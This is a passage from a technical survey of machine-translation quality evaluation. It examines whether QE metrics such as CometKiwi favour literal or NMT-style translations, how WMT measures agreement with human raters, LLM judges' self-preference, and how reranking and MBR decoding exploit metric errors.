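| MetricX-24 XL | 0.98 | 0 of 9 | 0.07 |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.76 | 0 of 9 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-3-32B as judge | 1.07 | 7 of 9 | −0.15 |
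| Gemma-4-31B as judge | 0.47 | 0 of 9 | 0.95 |

CometKiwi-22 favoured the wrong translation in every language, but not all evaluators trained on the older ratings did. The three MetricX-24 models differ mainly in size, and the two larger ones favoured the idiomatic version in every language. Marmonier and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise more expressions, which is plausible because nobody can work out the meaning of an idiom from its words. Training also matters, since MetricX-24 did much better than MetricX-23 at the same size. The researchers think this is due to more MQM ratings or to training one model to work both with and without references. The artificial examples added to MetricX-24 might also have helped.

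Using an LLM judge doesn't guarantee a better result. OLMo-3-32B is about as large as Gemma-4-31B but still favoured literal translations in most languages, perhaps because it was trained on less multilingual text.

The 1,200 longer segments for each language are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they repeat the same few idioms in different combinations. French has only 20 of the original sentences, and most other languages have 15. The agreement across nine languages is more convincing than the figures for any single one. The sentences are also extreme cases, since translating an idiom literally is a mistake. The test therefore doesn't show whether CometKiwi scores free wording lower when a literal translation would be equally correct.

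Tests on more natural material gave similar results. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,530 human scores for translations of non-literal language and found that traditional metrics scored these translations inaccurately. LLM judges also had problems, including inconsistent scores and missing knowledge of recent expressions.

In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) studied 71 lines from Soviet film comedies that Russian speakers still quote in conversation. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the films under six conditions, and in some of these the models were told which lines mattered and why. In one line, an actor playing a wolf introduces himself in rhyme. Without help, Opus 5.5 translated the line accurately but didn't rhyme it. With an explanation of the joke, it wrote "I'm the big bad wolf, so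 grim and gruff" and completed the rhyme.

One of the authors scored the translated lines without knowing which condition had produced them. For GPT-6 Sol, CometKiwi's ranking of the six conditions correlated with the human ranking at −0.67 on average, and MetricX-24's at −0.61. For Opus 5.5, the values were −0.55 and −0.25. These metrics tended to rank unaided translation among the best conditions and translation with an explanation among the worst, roughly the reverse of the human ranking. Zamaraeva and colleagues used the Large version of MetricX-24, which also gave literal translations of idioms higher scores in most languages, so the XXL version might have done better. The only human rater had also helped to write the explanations. Still, the experiment shows that scoring that rewards wording close to the source can mislead someone comparing prompts for one LLM, even with no NMT system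 involved.

### Do LLMs translate less literally?

A preference for literal translations puts LLMs at a disadvantage against NMT systems only if LLMs translate less literally. Earlier research on GPT models reported that they do, especially with idioms. More recently, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot compared human translators, two NLLB models and six LLMs on translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties (*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, 2026). Their literality index runs from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal) and combines six measures, including how many words in the translation line up with words in the source and how similar the sentence structures are.

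| Translator | Literality index |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.582 |
| NLLB-3.3B, random sampling | 0.583 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.594 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 0.603 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.611–0.614 |
| NLLB-3.3B, beam search | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.617–0.623 |
| NLLB-600M, beam search | 0.619 |

The ranges cover runs with and without reasoning. NMT systems usually use beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. Gemma-4-31B's translations were 0.02 less literal than those of NLLB-3.3B with beam search, but Qwen3-8B's were slightly more literal. Sampling words at random according to their probabilities made NLLB-3.3B's translations 0.03 less literal, a bigger change than replacing it with any of the LLMs, but also made them much worse. The kind of system is therefore a poor guide to how literal a translation will be.

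The comparison may miss part of the difference. Marmonier and colleagues kept only translations with a good reference-based MetricX-24 score, so that they wouldn't mistake errors for free translation. This probably removed many of NLLB's worst translations of idioms, since nonsensical literal translations should score badly. The remaining NLLB translations may also come from easier sentences. Both NMT models belong to the same family, and none of the LLMs was in the French study.

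A small difference in literalness would hardly affect average scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that an LLM renders two more idioms correctly than an NMT system in a text of 100 sentences, and is otherwise equally good. If CometKiwi gives a literal rendering of an idiom 0.73 and an idiomatic one 0.60, roughly the French ratio, the LLM's average falls by only 0.0026. But anyone using CometKiwi to choose the better translation of each sentence would choose the wrong one for both of those idioms. The harm would be concentrated in texts full of figurative language.

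The effect could also be larger when an LLM revises its own work. In the study, LLMs produced up to five successive versions of a translation, and the versions became less literal on average with each revision. Gemma's fifth versions scored about 0.53 on the index, well below the human translations. CometKiwi-22 might therefore score an early draft above a later one even if the later one is better. It is uncertain whether the later versions in the study were better, because Gemma-4-31B's reference-based error score rose from 3.5 for the first version to 4.1 for the fifth. That rise could reflect a real decline in quality, a metric that penalises free wording, or harder texts among those with five versions.

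### Literary translation

LLMs translate literary texts more literally than humans do, although these texts often call for free translation and so should show the problem most clearly. Zhang, Eger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproduction*, examined translations of metaphors, wordplay and similar passages in excerpts from classic English novels. Trained annotators rated how acceptable and how creative each translation was. They rated 24% of the human translations into Chinese as highly creative, compared with 3% for the three best LLMs in this part of the study. For Dutch, the figures were 12% and 2%.

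The more creative translations were not always the more acceptable ones. In Dutch, 32% of the human translations were highly acceptable, compared with 40% of the LLM translations, possibly because some of the published translations were old. In Chinese, the human translations were both more creative and more often highly acceptable, at 77% compared with 60%.

Zhang and colleagues then used an LLM judge to extend the English–Chinese comparison to 23 models and four prompts. Their creativity score is the number of acceptable creative solutions minus the number of unacceptable translations, divided by the number of passages. Human translators scored 0.246, and the best model, Mistral-Large, scored 0.167. Only three models ever exceeded 0.1, and prompts that encouraged creativity helped only modestly. The researchers didn't test any NMT systems, so their results don't show whether LLMs or NMT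 systems translate more freely.

An evaluator that rewards literalness would therefore be most unfair to human translators. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024) reports that automatic metrics rated the published human translation as better at most 20% of the time, whereas human judges who simply picked the best and worst versions preferred it 80–100% of the time. A more recent reader study, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), summarises evidence that trained metrics are poor measures of literary quality.

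More ratings of the usual kind might not solve this. Student raters using MQM in the 2024 study judged nearly 60% of the human translations to be no better than the machine ones. A QE model trained on such ratings could predict them perfectly and still undervalue a good literary translation.

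## Agreement with human raters in the yearly WMT evaluations

Every year, WMT tests automatic evaluators against human ratings of the systems in its translation contest. In 2024, evaluators trained on older ratings still agreed well with the raters, although many of the systems were LLMs. In 2025 and 2026, CometKiwi fell far behind the best LLM judges and even behind chrF, which only compares character sequences with a reference. Unfamiliar LLM output may be part of the reason, but the tests also changed in other ways, and the new languages probably matter at least as much.

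Automatic scores have favoured one kind of system before. In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed that BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, underrated a rule-based system compared with statistical ones. A plausible reason is that statistical systems learned their phrases from human translations, so they tended to choose the same words as the reference. The researchers could see the bias because they looked at each system separately, which WMT's reports rarely do for NMT systems and LLMs.

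### How WMT measures agreement

At the system level, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For every pair of systems, it runs one significance test on the human ratings and another on the evaluator's scores. Each test gives a p-value, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and near 0.5 if there is little to choose between them. The evaluator's result for that pair is

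1 − |p_human − p_evaluator|

If the raters clearly prefer system X to system Y (p = 0.03), an evaluator whose scores weakly favor X (p = 0.30) gets 0.73 for this pair, and one whose scores clearly favor Y (p = 0.97) gets 0.06. SPA is the average of these values over all pairs. An evaluator with no information about the systems scores near 0.5. The source-only Sentinel model, whose average score is the same for every system, got 0.509 in 2025.

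In 2024 and 2025, WMT measured segment-level agreement by accuracy with tie calibration. This is how often an evaluator matches the raters on whether the first of two translations of the same source is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. Models such as CometKiwi almost never give two different translations the same score, so WMT counts small differences in score as ties. For each evaluator, it sets the cut-off at the value that gives the highest accuracy.

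The share of ties in the human ratings therefore matters a lot. Source-only Sentinel always predicts a tie, so its accuracy equals that share. For English–Spanish in 2024, the share was 68.0%, and all 26 evaluators in Freitag and colleagues' ranking scored between 68.0% and 68.9%, so the test barely distinguished them.

In 2025, raters tied only about 19% of pairs, so an evaluator that ordered translations at random would have been right about 40% of the time. Claude 4, used as a judge, was right only 35% of the time, yet it was among the best at ranking systems. It probably gave many translations the same score. The cut-off can add ties but can't break them, so a judge that uses only a few round numbers is marked wrong on every pair that it ties and the raters don't. This probably also lowered GPT-4.1's segment-level score, which at 0.489 was barely above CometKiwi's 0.484.

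For 2026, WMT switched to pairwise difference Pearson (PDP), a measure from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. For each pair of translations of the same source, PDP takes the difference between their human ratings and the difference between the evaluator's scores. It then correlates these differences over all pairs. Giving two translations the same score lowers an evaluator's PDP very little if raters gave them 82 and 80, but much more if raters gave them 90 and 40.

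No predictor can agree perfectly with human raters on either measure, because single ratings are noisy. In a test described in *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English on a 100-point scale. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Between two translations of the same text, an annotator's preference matched the gold standard, an average of expert-revised scores, only 54.7% of the time. A segment-level accuracy of 0.55 at WMT may therefore be better than it looks, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

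### The 2026 results

The latest ratings cover 48 systems and 102,060 annotation items, according to *In the Blind* (2026). Raters used a form of ESA that showed them three translations at a time. The table shows results from the official report, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3*, for the eight language pairs the organisers prioritised.

| Evaluator | Reference | System level (SPA) | Segment level (PDP) |
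|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

CometKiwi is last in both columns. It has to assess meaning from the source alone, with a much smaller base model than any of the LLM judges. The LLM judges also had no reference, so the missing reference can't be the whole explanation. Neither can the old ratings, because COMET-22 was trained on the same ones and did far better with a reference.

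However, very large models may not be necessary for evaluating translation quality. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the official report with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

The WMT26 references all began as machine translations, so they could favour systems whose output they resemble. Any such bias had a limited effect at the system level, since chrF depends entirely on the reference and its agreement with human raters still reached 0.890.

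### The same evaluators over three years

CometKiwi-22, COMET-22 and chrF did not change between 2024 and 2026, so any change in their results must come from the tests. The table gives their SPA in each year. The 2024 figures are averages over that year's three language pairs, and the 2025 figures cover the 14 pairs with references.

| Evaluator | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.734 | 0.526 | 0.724 |
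| COMET-22 | 0.823 | 0.709 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.890 |
| An LLM judge (GEMBA-ESA, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.924 |

LLMs made up a large share of the systems in all three years, so their presence alone can't explain why CometKiwi's agreement with human raters fell by 0.21 in 2025 and recovered by 0.20 in 2026. chrF and COMET-22 also rose in 2026, which suggests that part of the recovery came from systems that were easier to rank. CometKiwi was 0.04 ahead of chrF in 2024, 0.26 behind in 2025 and still 0.17 behind in 2026, so its weaker performance relative to chrF since 2025 still needs an explanation.

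### Evaluators trained on older ratings in 2024

Freitag and colleagues used the 2024 evaluation to test whether translation metrics still worked on LLM translations, and concluded that they did. At least eight of the 16 machine systems in their English–German analysis were LLMs. Each metric's overall score averaged six results, one at each of the two levels for each of the three language pairs. MetricX-24, which was probably not trained on any LLM translations, scored 0.721, close to the top, and 0.714 without a reference translation.

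That is good evidence that an evaluator trained on old ratings can still judge LLM output well. The test had no comparable set of NMT translations, so it doesn't show whether MetricX-24 would have done even better on NMT output.

In 2024, CometKiwi scored 0.640 overall, ahead of chrF (0.608) but slightly behind a Sentinel model that sees only the translation (0.650). CometKiwi may therefore have done fairly well in large part by judging how well the translation reads. The same Sentinel model also scored higher than CometKiwi at the system level in 2025, with 0.572 to 0.526.

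The 2024 entry damonmonli was trained with a domain-adversarial loss, meant to make the evaluator robust to changes of translation system and language pair. A second network learns to identify an input's domain from the evaluator's internal vectors, while the evaluator learns to produce vectors that don't reveal it. If familiarity with particular systems were a serious problem, one might expect this to help.

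The damonmonli entry scored only 0.635 overall, just below CometKiwi. Its SPA was the highest for Japanese–Chinese, at 0.911, but only 0.696 for English–German and 0.607 for English–Spanish. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training, because damonmonli also differed from COMET in its base model and in how it used the ratings. Its developers also built monmonli, a version without the adversarial part, and comparing the two would be a much better test.

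### Why did CometKiwi do so badly in 2025?

At the system level, CometKiwi's 0.526 in 2025 was hardly better than the 0.509 of an evaluator that never sees the translations. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by the order of the results, with chrF at 0.789 above most learned metrics. They point to several changes in the test:

- An automatic difficulty estimator selected source texts that are hard to translate.
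- The segments were longer, more like paragraphs, so there were fewer of them.
- The number of language pairs rose from three to 16, and the quality of the translations varied more.

To check whether SPA itself was responsible, they also measured how often each evaluator ranked two systems in the same order as the human raters did. CometKiwi scored 0.515 and chrF 0.783, so the choice of measure made almost no difference.

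Longer segments could explain CometKiwi's weaker results in 2025, since it scores long texts too low. But the English–German segments in 2024 already averaged about 2.4 sentences, and CometKiwi did much better on those. One 2025 entry, SEGALE-QE, split each text into sentences, scored them separately and averaged the results. Its SPA was 0.654, compared with 0.681 for the reference-free version of MetricX-25, which scored whole segments. The two entries differ in other ways, but splitting had no obvious benefit.

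The evidence that unfamiliar languages matter is stronger. Of the three language pairs in 2024, only English–German had earlier MQM ratings for metrics to train on. On that pair, MetricX-24 without a reference had a higher SPA (0.878) than GEMBA-ESA (0.793), an LLM judge with no such training. GEMBA-ESA scored higher on the two new pairs, with 0.838 against 0.789 for English–Spanish and 0.908 against 0.875 for Japanese–Chinese. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the missing training data put the learned metrics at a disadvantage. In 2025, many more pairs were new, including English into Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic.

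Another 2025 analysis, by Lavie and colleagues, supports this indirectly. It compared language pairs that had excellent references, such as English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, with three that had poor ones: English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. On the pairs with poor references, chrF's SPA was 0.15 lower, but Llama 3.1 8B and two other small LLM judges did about 0.2 better. These judges were given no references, so reference quality can't have affected their scores. They probably did better because they handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic. The same is likely to be true of CometKiwi, although the report doesn't list its figure. chrF requires no knowledge of the language, which is an advantage when the language is unfamiliar and the reference is good.

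#### Unfamiliar LLM output

MetricX-25 was trained mostly on ratings of older systems, yet without a reference it reached 0.681, well above CometKiwi's 0.526. It has a much larger and newer base model than CometKiwi and was trained on many more ratings. Evidently, a QE model trained mostly on older data can still score much higher than CometKiwi did.

Training on newer ratings may still help. The three COMETpoly entries resemble ordinary COMET models and use XLM-R as their base, but their training data include ESA ratings. WMT introduced ESA in 2024, so those ratings must include LLM translations. The entries scored 0.606 to 0.626, which is 0.08 to 0.10 above CometKiwi. At least one of them also received alternative translations of the same source for comparison, so the gain can't be attributed to the ratings alone. The gain is about the size one might expect if unfamiliar output caused part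 of the problem.

Some LLMs also translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, a fault that CometKiwi's training data can hardly have covered. For example, systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic and wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator identified catastrophic translations, meaning those that a rater scored below 10 out of 100. They report an F1 score, which is high only if an evaluator finds most of these translations and flags few others by mistake.

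| Rater or evaluator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| MetricX-25, no reference | 77% | 45% | 51% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |

In the Arabic column, many evaluators got an F1 of exactly 76%, which is the score for flagging every translation if about 61% are catastrophic, so an F1 of 84% is less impressive than it looks. But over the six languages tested, CometKiwi was better at flagging catastrophic translations than every evaluator except Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and one built on OpenAI's o3. Its poor ranking of systems must therefore come mainly from other errors, most likely in comparing translations that are at least usable.

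The metric-tuned systems in the contest don't explain CometKiwi's low 2025 result either, since leaving them out raised its SPA only to 0.551. The result seems to come from using a small, old model, without reference translations, on languages it handles poorly. LLM output may have lowered agreement further, but no analysis from that year isolates its effect.

#### How large a difference has to be

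The 2025 data show that small differences in CometKiwi scores mean little. Lavie and colleagues estimated that two systems' average CometKiwi scores must differ by 0.048 before there is an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. But a gap of only 0.0046 is enough for an 80% chance that the difference in CometKiwi scores will itself be statistically significant.

A developer who relies on that test could therefore announce an improvement based on a gap about a tenth of the size that would convince human raters. The mismatch is only about fourfold for COMET-22 (0.017 versus 0.0041) and chrF (2.8 versus 0.66). These values are averages over many languages and systems and could differ for any particular pair.

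### What pooled results can hide

The official results pool all contestants, which can hide a level bias. Suppose a contest has 12 LLMs and four NMT systems. Of the 120 possible pairs, 66 contain two LLMs, six contain two NMT systems and 48 contain one of each. If an evaluator has an SPA of 0.80 on pairs of the same kind, but a bias towards NMT systems lowers it to 0.70 on mixed pairs, its overall SPA is 0.76. An unbiased evaluator with an SPA of 0.76 on both same-kind and mixed pairs would get the same overall result.

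WMT's segment-level measures don't test the main finding of the French post-editing study either, because they never compare one system's translations of different source segments. CometKiwi's weak segment-level results in 2025 and 2026 therefore don't confirm that QE models rank an LLM's segments less accurately than an NMT system's.

The 2025 report does not split its results by type of system. Its closest analysis excludes metric-tuned systems, but the remaining systems still include both general-purpose LLMs and public translation services. Avramidis and colleagues did separate NMT and LLM translations, but in a challenge set and only for metrics that used a reference. The system-by-system curves of von Däniken and colleagues come from 2023, when few LLMs took part.

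The opportunity for such a split is also shrinking, because dedicated NMT systems are disappearing from the contest. In the 2026 programme on Machine Translate, many of the contestants' paper titles mention LLMs or AI agents, and none mentions a new dedicated NMT system. One entry, Apertium, translates with dictionaries and rules, so the contest now includes the kind of system that BLEU underrated 20 years ago. If the organisers want to compare against NMT systems, they may soon have to add some themselves.

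The 2024 data could still be used to test for a level bias, since Freitag and colleagues released the translations, human ratings and evaluator scores. For English–German, raters gave ONLINE-B, an anonymous commercial service, an average of 1.81 MQM penalty points and Mistral Large 1.93. If ONLINE-B was an NMT system, which WMT doesn't disclose, a large gap between an evaluator's average scores for these two would suggest a level bias. A consistent gap across several such pairs would be much stronger evidence than any of the pooled figures.

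## Experiments where the evaluator and the translator are connected

LLM judges tend to rank their own translations higher than other judges do, at least for translations from languages the models handle poorly. CometKiwi can't favor its own translations, because it doesn't translate. But it can overrate a system that developers tuned with CometKiwi or a similar metric. Many of the systems that developers now tune are LLMs, so a metric trained on ratings of NMT output can score an LLM too high.

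### Do LLM judges favour their own translations?

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translate the same texts and then score all three translations from 1 to 6, without a reference. They converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best. A model's self-bias is the average rank it gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it:

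bias(A) = rank of A according to A − average rank of A according to B and C

The table shows average ranks for translations into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. In this experiment, each judge had also written the texts to be translated. A negative value means the model ranks itself better than the others rank it.

| Translator | Gemini as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
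| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 each rank their own translations first, but the other two judges both rank Claude's last. Self-bias, the score a judge gives itself minus the average score the other two give it, is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55 for Claude, −0.26 for Gemini and −0.29 for GPT-4.1.

The judges must often have given equal scores, because the average ranks here are around 1.4 to 1.5, whereas three translations ranked without ties would average 2. Frequent ties improve every translator's rank, including the judge's own, and this shows up as self-bias in the measure. Subtracting each judge's average rank over the three translators before calculating the bias corrects for this, and gives −0.27 for Gemini, −0.40 for GPT-4.1 and −0.44 for Claude. All three still favour themselves, but Claude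 stands out less.

To test judging alone, Xu and colleagues took 200 human-written texts per direction from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set.

| Average self-bias | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four directions into English | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| English into Bemba and Aymara | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The bias is clear for translations into English and close to zero for translations out of English. It may also be small for major languages. In a Chinese–English test with texts written by the LLMs, each judge gave its own translations the highest average score, but the margin was less than 0.1 points on the six-point scale. Nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, so this test was unlikely to show a large bias.

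Xu and colleagues argue that the bias from writing the texts and the bias from judging the translations compound each other. The combined bias is larger than the bias from writing alone, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it is smaller than the bias from judging alone (−0.26 compared with −0.30 for Gemini, and −0.29 compared with −0.44 for GPT-4.1). This comparison is loose because the two experiments used different texts, but it gives little support for compounding in those two models.

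They also suggest that the direction of translation matters because an LLM writing in a language it knows poorly falls back on its own repetitive patterns, which it can then translate and recognise more easily. That can't explain the results on FLORES-200, because humans wrote those texts.

GPT-4.1 might score its own translations highly because it repeats its translation errors when judging. If it misinterprets a Bemba word, it will translate the word wrongly and then accept the wrong translation, whereas a judge that interprets the word correctly will mark it down. This would be a problem for anyone relying on GPT-4.1's scores, but it is different from a bias toward its own style. Having another model paraphrase the translations before judging could separate the two explanations, because paraphrasing should reduce the effect of a style bias but not that of a repeated error.

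### Are the other judges a fair standard?

The measure estimates true quality by averaging the two other judges, but those judges have biases too. Suppose that three models translate equally well and never tie, so each should have an average rank of 2. B and C each move themselves up by 0.4, which pushes each of the other two models down by 0.2. A is unbiased and ranks itself at 2.0, but B and C rank it at 2.2, so A appears to have a self-bias of −0.2.

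If all three rank their own output 0.4 of a rank too high, each has a measured bias of 1.6 − 2.2 = −0.6. The measure then overstates the effect by half, so a reported −0.30 would correspond to 0.2 of a rank.

The measure also misses any bias that the judges share. If all three overrate LLM translations in general, their rankings of one another won't reveal it. That bias matters most when comparing LLMs with NMT systems, and the experiment included no NMT system. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only relative preference and that human ratings would help separate that preference from real differences in quality.

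*Pride and Prejudice* (2024), an earlier study of self-bias, includes a task in which the model has to use certain words in a text. A simple search shows whether the words are there, so researchers can directly check the model's assessment of its own text. Translation has no equally simple check, and human ratings are the nearest substitute.

Agrawal and colleagues studied high-quality translations from WMT 2023 that human raters had checked for errors. For each translation system, they counted how often an evaluator gave near-perfect scores, separately for translations in which the raters had found no errors and those in which they had found some. GEMBA-MQM, which runs on GPT-4, often reported no errors in GPT-4 translations in which the raters had found errors.

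This could be self-preference, but GPT-4 was also a strong system whose errors may have been hard for any judge to spot. Self-preference is somewhat more likely because, in the data of von Däniken and colleagues, GEMBA-MQM also rated GPT-4 more favorably than XCOMET did.

Whether judges also favour *related* models is less clear. The summarisation scorers built on BART and T5 did so, but they are much smaller than current judges. Xu and colleagues' data include a small test for translation, in which the judges also ranked three open models on Bemba, including Gemma 3, which Google develops alongside Gemini. Gemini gave Gemma an average rank of 1.13, compared with 1.11 from GPT-4.1 and 1.16 from Claude, so it showed no sign of favouring the related model. However, every judge ranked Gemma best of the three, so favouritism could have improved its rank only slightly.

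One WMT25 evaluator scored translations from the model it was built on. According to Lavie and colleagues, UvA-MT used the average likelihood of a translation under a version of Gemma 3 12B as its score, and that model also competed in the translation contest. Its SPA was only 0.466, no better than guessing, and fell to 0.374 in an analysis limited mainly to general-purpose LLMs and public translation services. That analysis probably left out UvA-MT's own translations, in which case scoring them was not the main reason for its poor result.

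### When a system writes part of the test

Even a scorer unconnected to any translator can give a skewed comparison if one of the translators wrote the source texts. Xu and colleagues had each LLM write 200 texts per translation direction and scored all the translations with the reference-free version of MetricX. When translating into English, models tended to rank better on their own texts than on the others', by 0.12 for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude.

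MetricX may not be wrong here, since a model may really translate its own writing better. For example, 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara repeated the same words over and over. When the three models translated the faulty Bemba texts, the repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's translations, 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's. The scores could be right for those texts and still mislead someone who wants to translate ordinary Bemba. The same would apply to CometKiwi.

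References raise a similar problem, because their style can lead metrics to prefer machine output in the same style. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) therefore had people paraphrase them. The usual alternative then was an ordinary human translation, but corrected machine output is now often the better choice. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at how human references ranked when WMT's MQM raters scored them alongside the contest systems. A human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

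*Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of producing reference translations. For English–German, GPT-4 translations corrected by professionals averaged 2.98 MQM penalty points per segment, compared with 3.79 for a new professional translation. The paper estimates that correction costs about 60% as much as translating from scratch.

But a corrected translation still resembles its draft. The table shows how much the two overlap, measured with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

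| Draft | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 95 | 88 |
| Best contest system | 81 | 84 |
| Middling contest system | 70 | 68 |

GPT-4 was the best English–German system, and the editors left 146 of its 460 segments unchanged. If the edited translations became the references, GPT-4 would get a perfect TER on nearly a third of the test.

Liu and colleagues did not test how much this changes the scores, but their public data would allow it, because they include corrected translations from both GPT-4 and ONLINE-G, the middling system. One could score both systems against each set of references. Suppose GPT-4 leads by 8 points with references based on its own drafts and by 2 points with references based on ONLINE-G's. If writing the drafts helps both systems equally, it adds 3 points to a system's score, and GPT-4's real lead is 5.

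The bias can also work against LLMs. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Amazon, which wanted to improve GPT-OSS 120B using editors' corrections of earlier NMT systems' translations into Hindi and Turkish. The LLM already translated better in most respects, and the corrections kept much of the old systems' vocabulary and sentence structure. If the LLM used a conversational Hindi word where the correction had a formal one, BLEU and TER would penalise it even when Amazon's style guide called for the conversational word. Dhaipule and colleagues therefore rejected reference-based metrics for their evaluation.

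With references like these, TER would underrate an LLM, but in the French post-editing study it probably overrated DeepSeek-R1. A criterion score based on corrected translations can therefore favour either kind of system, depending on which one produced the drafts that were corrected.

Corrected references are still useful. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, found that metrics usually worked better with them than with the original references, although ideally every system would have its own corrected version. The choice of metric also matters. Vamvas and colleagues cite evidence from speech translation that corrected references seem to inflate BLEU scores but not COMET scores.

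### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Developers can use a metric to choose the final translation. In reranking, the system generates many candidate translations of a source text, a QE model scores each one, and the system outputs the highest-scoring one.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does this with a reference-based metric. Since no real reference is available, it uses the candidates as references for one another. With n candidates and a metric u, it chooses

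ŷ = argmax_i (1/n) Σ_j u(y_i, y_j)

This favours a candidate that scores well against many of the others. Suppose u gives 0.9 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C, whichever is the reference. A then averages 0.70, B 0.65 and C 0.45, not counting comparisons of a candidate with itself, so the system outputs A.

Both methods select for the metric's errors as well as for quality. Suppose that, among 128 candidates, true quality and the metric's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will then be about 3.7 points above the average. Half of that is real quality and half is error, so the metric overrates the chosen translation by about 1.8 points. Another metric that shares half of the error variance would overrate it by about 0.9 points. Evaluating with a different metric therefore helps only to the extent that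 the two metrics make different errors.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* with 128 candidates per text from Gemini 1.0 Pro. They compared the chosen translations with Gemini's greedy output, which takes the most probable word piece at each step. The table shows automatic scores averaged over 14 language pairs and human scores in MQM penalty points. Lower is better for MetricX and the human scores.

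| Translation chosen by | MetricX-23 | CometKiwi-22 | COMET-22 | Human, English–German | Human, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 1.58 | 77.5 | 85.2 | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| MetricX-23 (MBR) | 0.66 | 77.7 | 84.9 | 2.38 | 3.15 |
| COMET-22 (MBR) | 1.40 | 78.7 | 87.4 | 2.07 | 2.65 |
| CometKiwi-XXL (reranking) | 1.43 | 78.7 | 85.2 | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| Average rank over several metrics | 1.09 | 78.5 | 86.4 | 1.89 | 2.49 |

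Reranking with CometKiwi-XXL improved the MetricX and CometKiwi-22 scores, but human raters found the English–German translations significantly worse. MBR decoding with MetricX more than halved the MetricX error score, but human raters of six language pairs found the translations no better than greedy output (1.59 penalty points compared with 1.52 for greedy).

The Chinese–English breakdown suggests why. The translations that MetricX chose had fewer fluency penalties than greedy output (0.28 vs. 0.42) but many more accuracy penalties (2.57 vs. 1.72). With so many candidates, a metric that overweights fluency will often pick one that reads well but mistranslates the source.

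These results are compatible with the simple model above, in which the chosen translation is better than an average candidate. Greedy output is usually better than an average random candidate too, so selection can improve on the average and still gain nothing over greedy output. Combining several metrics did bring a real gain, with 1.27 penalty points over the six language pairs, presumably because the metrics' errors partly cancelled out.

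Kovacs and colleagues also reranked with CometKiwi-22, but they had no human ratings for that version. The average CometKiwi-22 score rose from 77.5 to 81.9. This 4.4-point rise is nearly as large as the 4.8-point difference that usually accompanied a significant difference in human ratings at WMT25. Someone who saw only the CometKiwi scores could easily take it for a major improvement, even though the underlying LLM was the same.

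### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues call it metric interference when developers tune and evaluate a system with the same or related metrics. The interference is direct if developers use the metric to choose the final translation, as in MBR, and indirect if the metric influences the system's training.

One experiment tested how direct interference affects scores by comparing two ways of improving Tower-v2-7B, an LLM specialised in translation. One was to replace it with the 70-billion-parameter version, and the other was to use MBR with COMET-22. For English–Chinese, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences with the larger model and for about 63% with MBR. With MBR, sentences whose chrF scores did not change still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Between ordinary systems, a gain of that size would normally mean that humans prefer the new system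 about 95% of the time.

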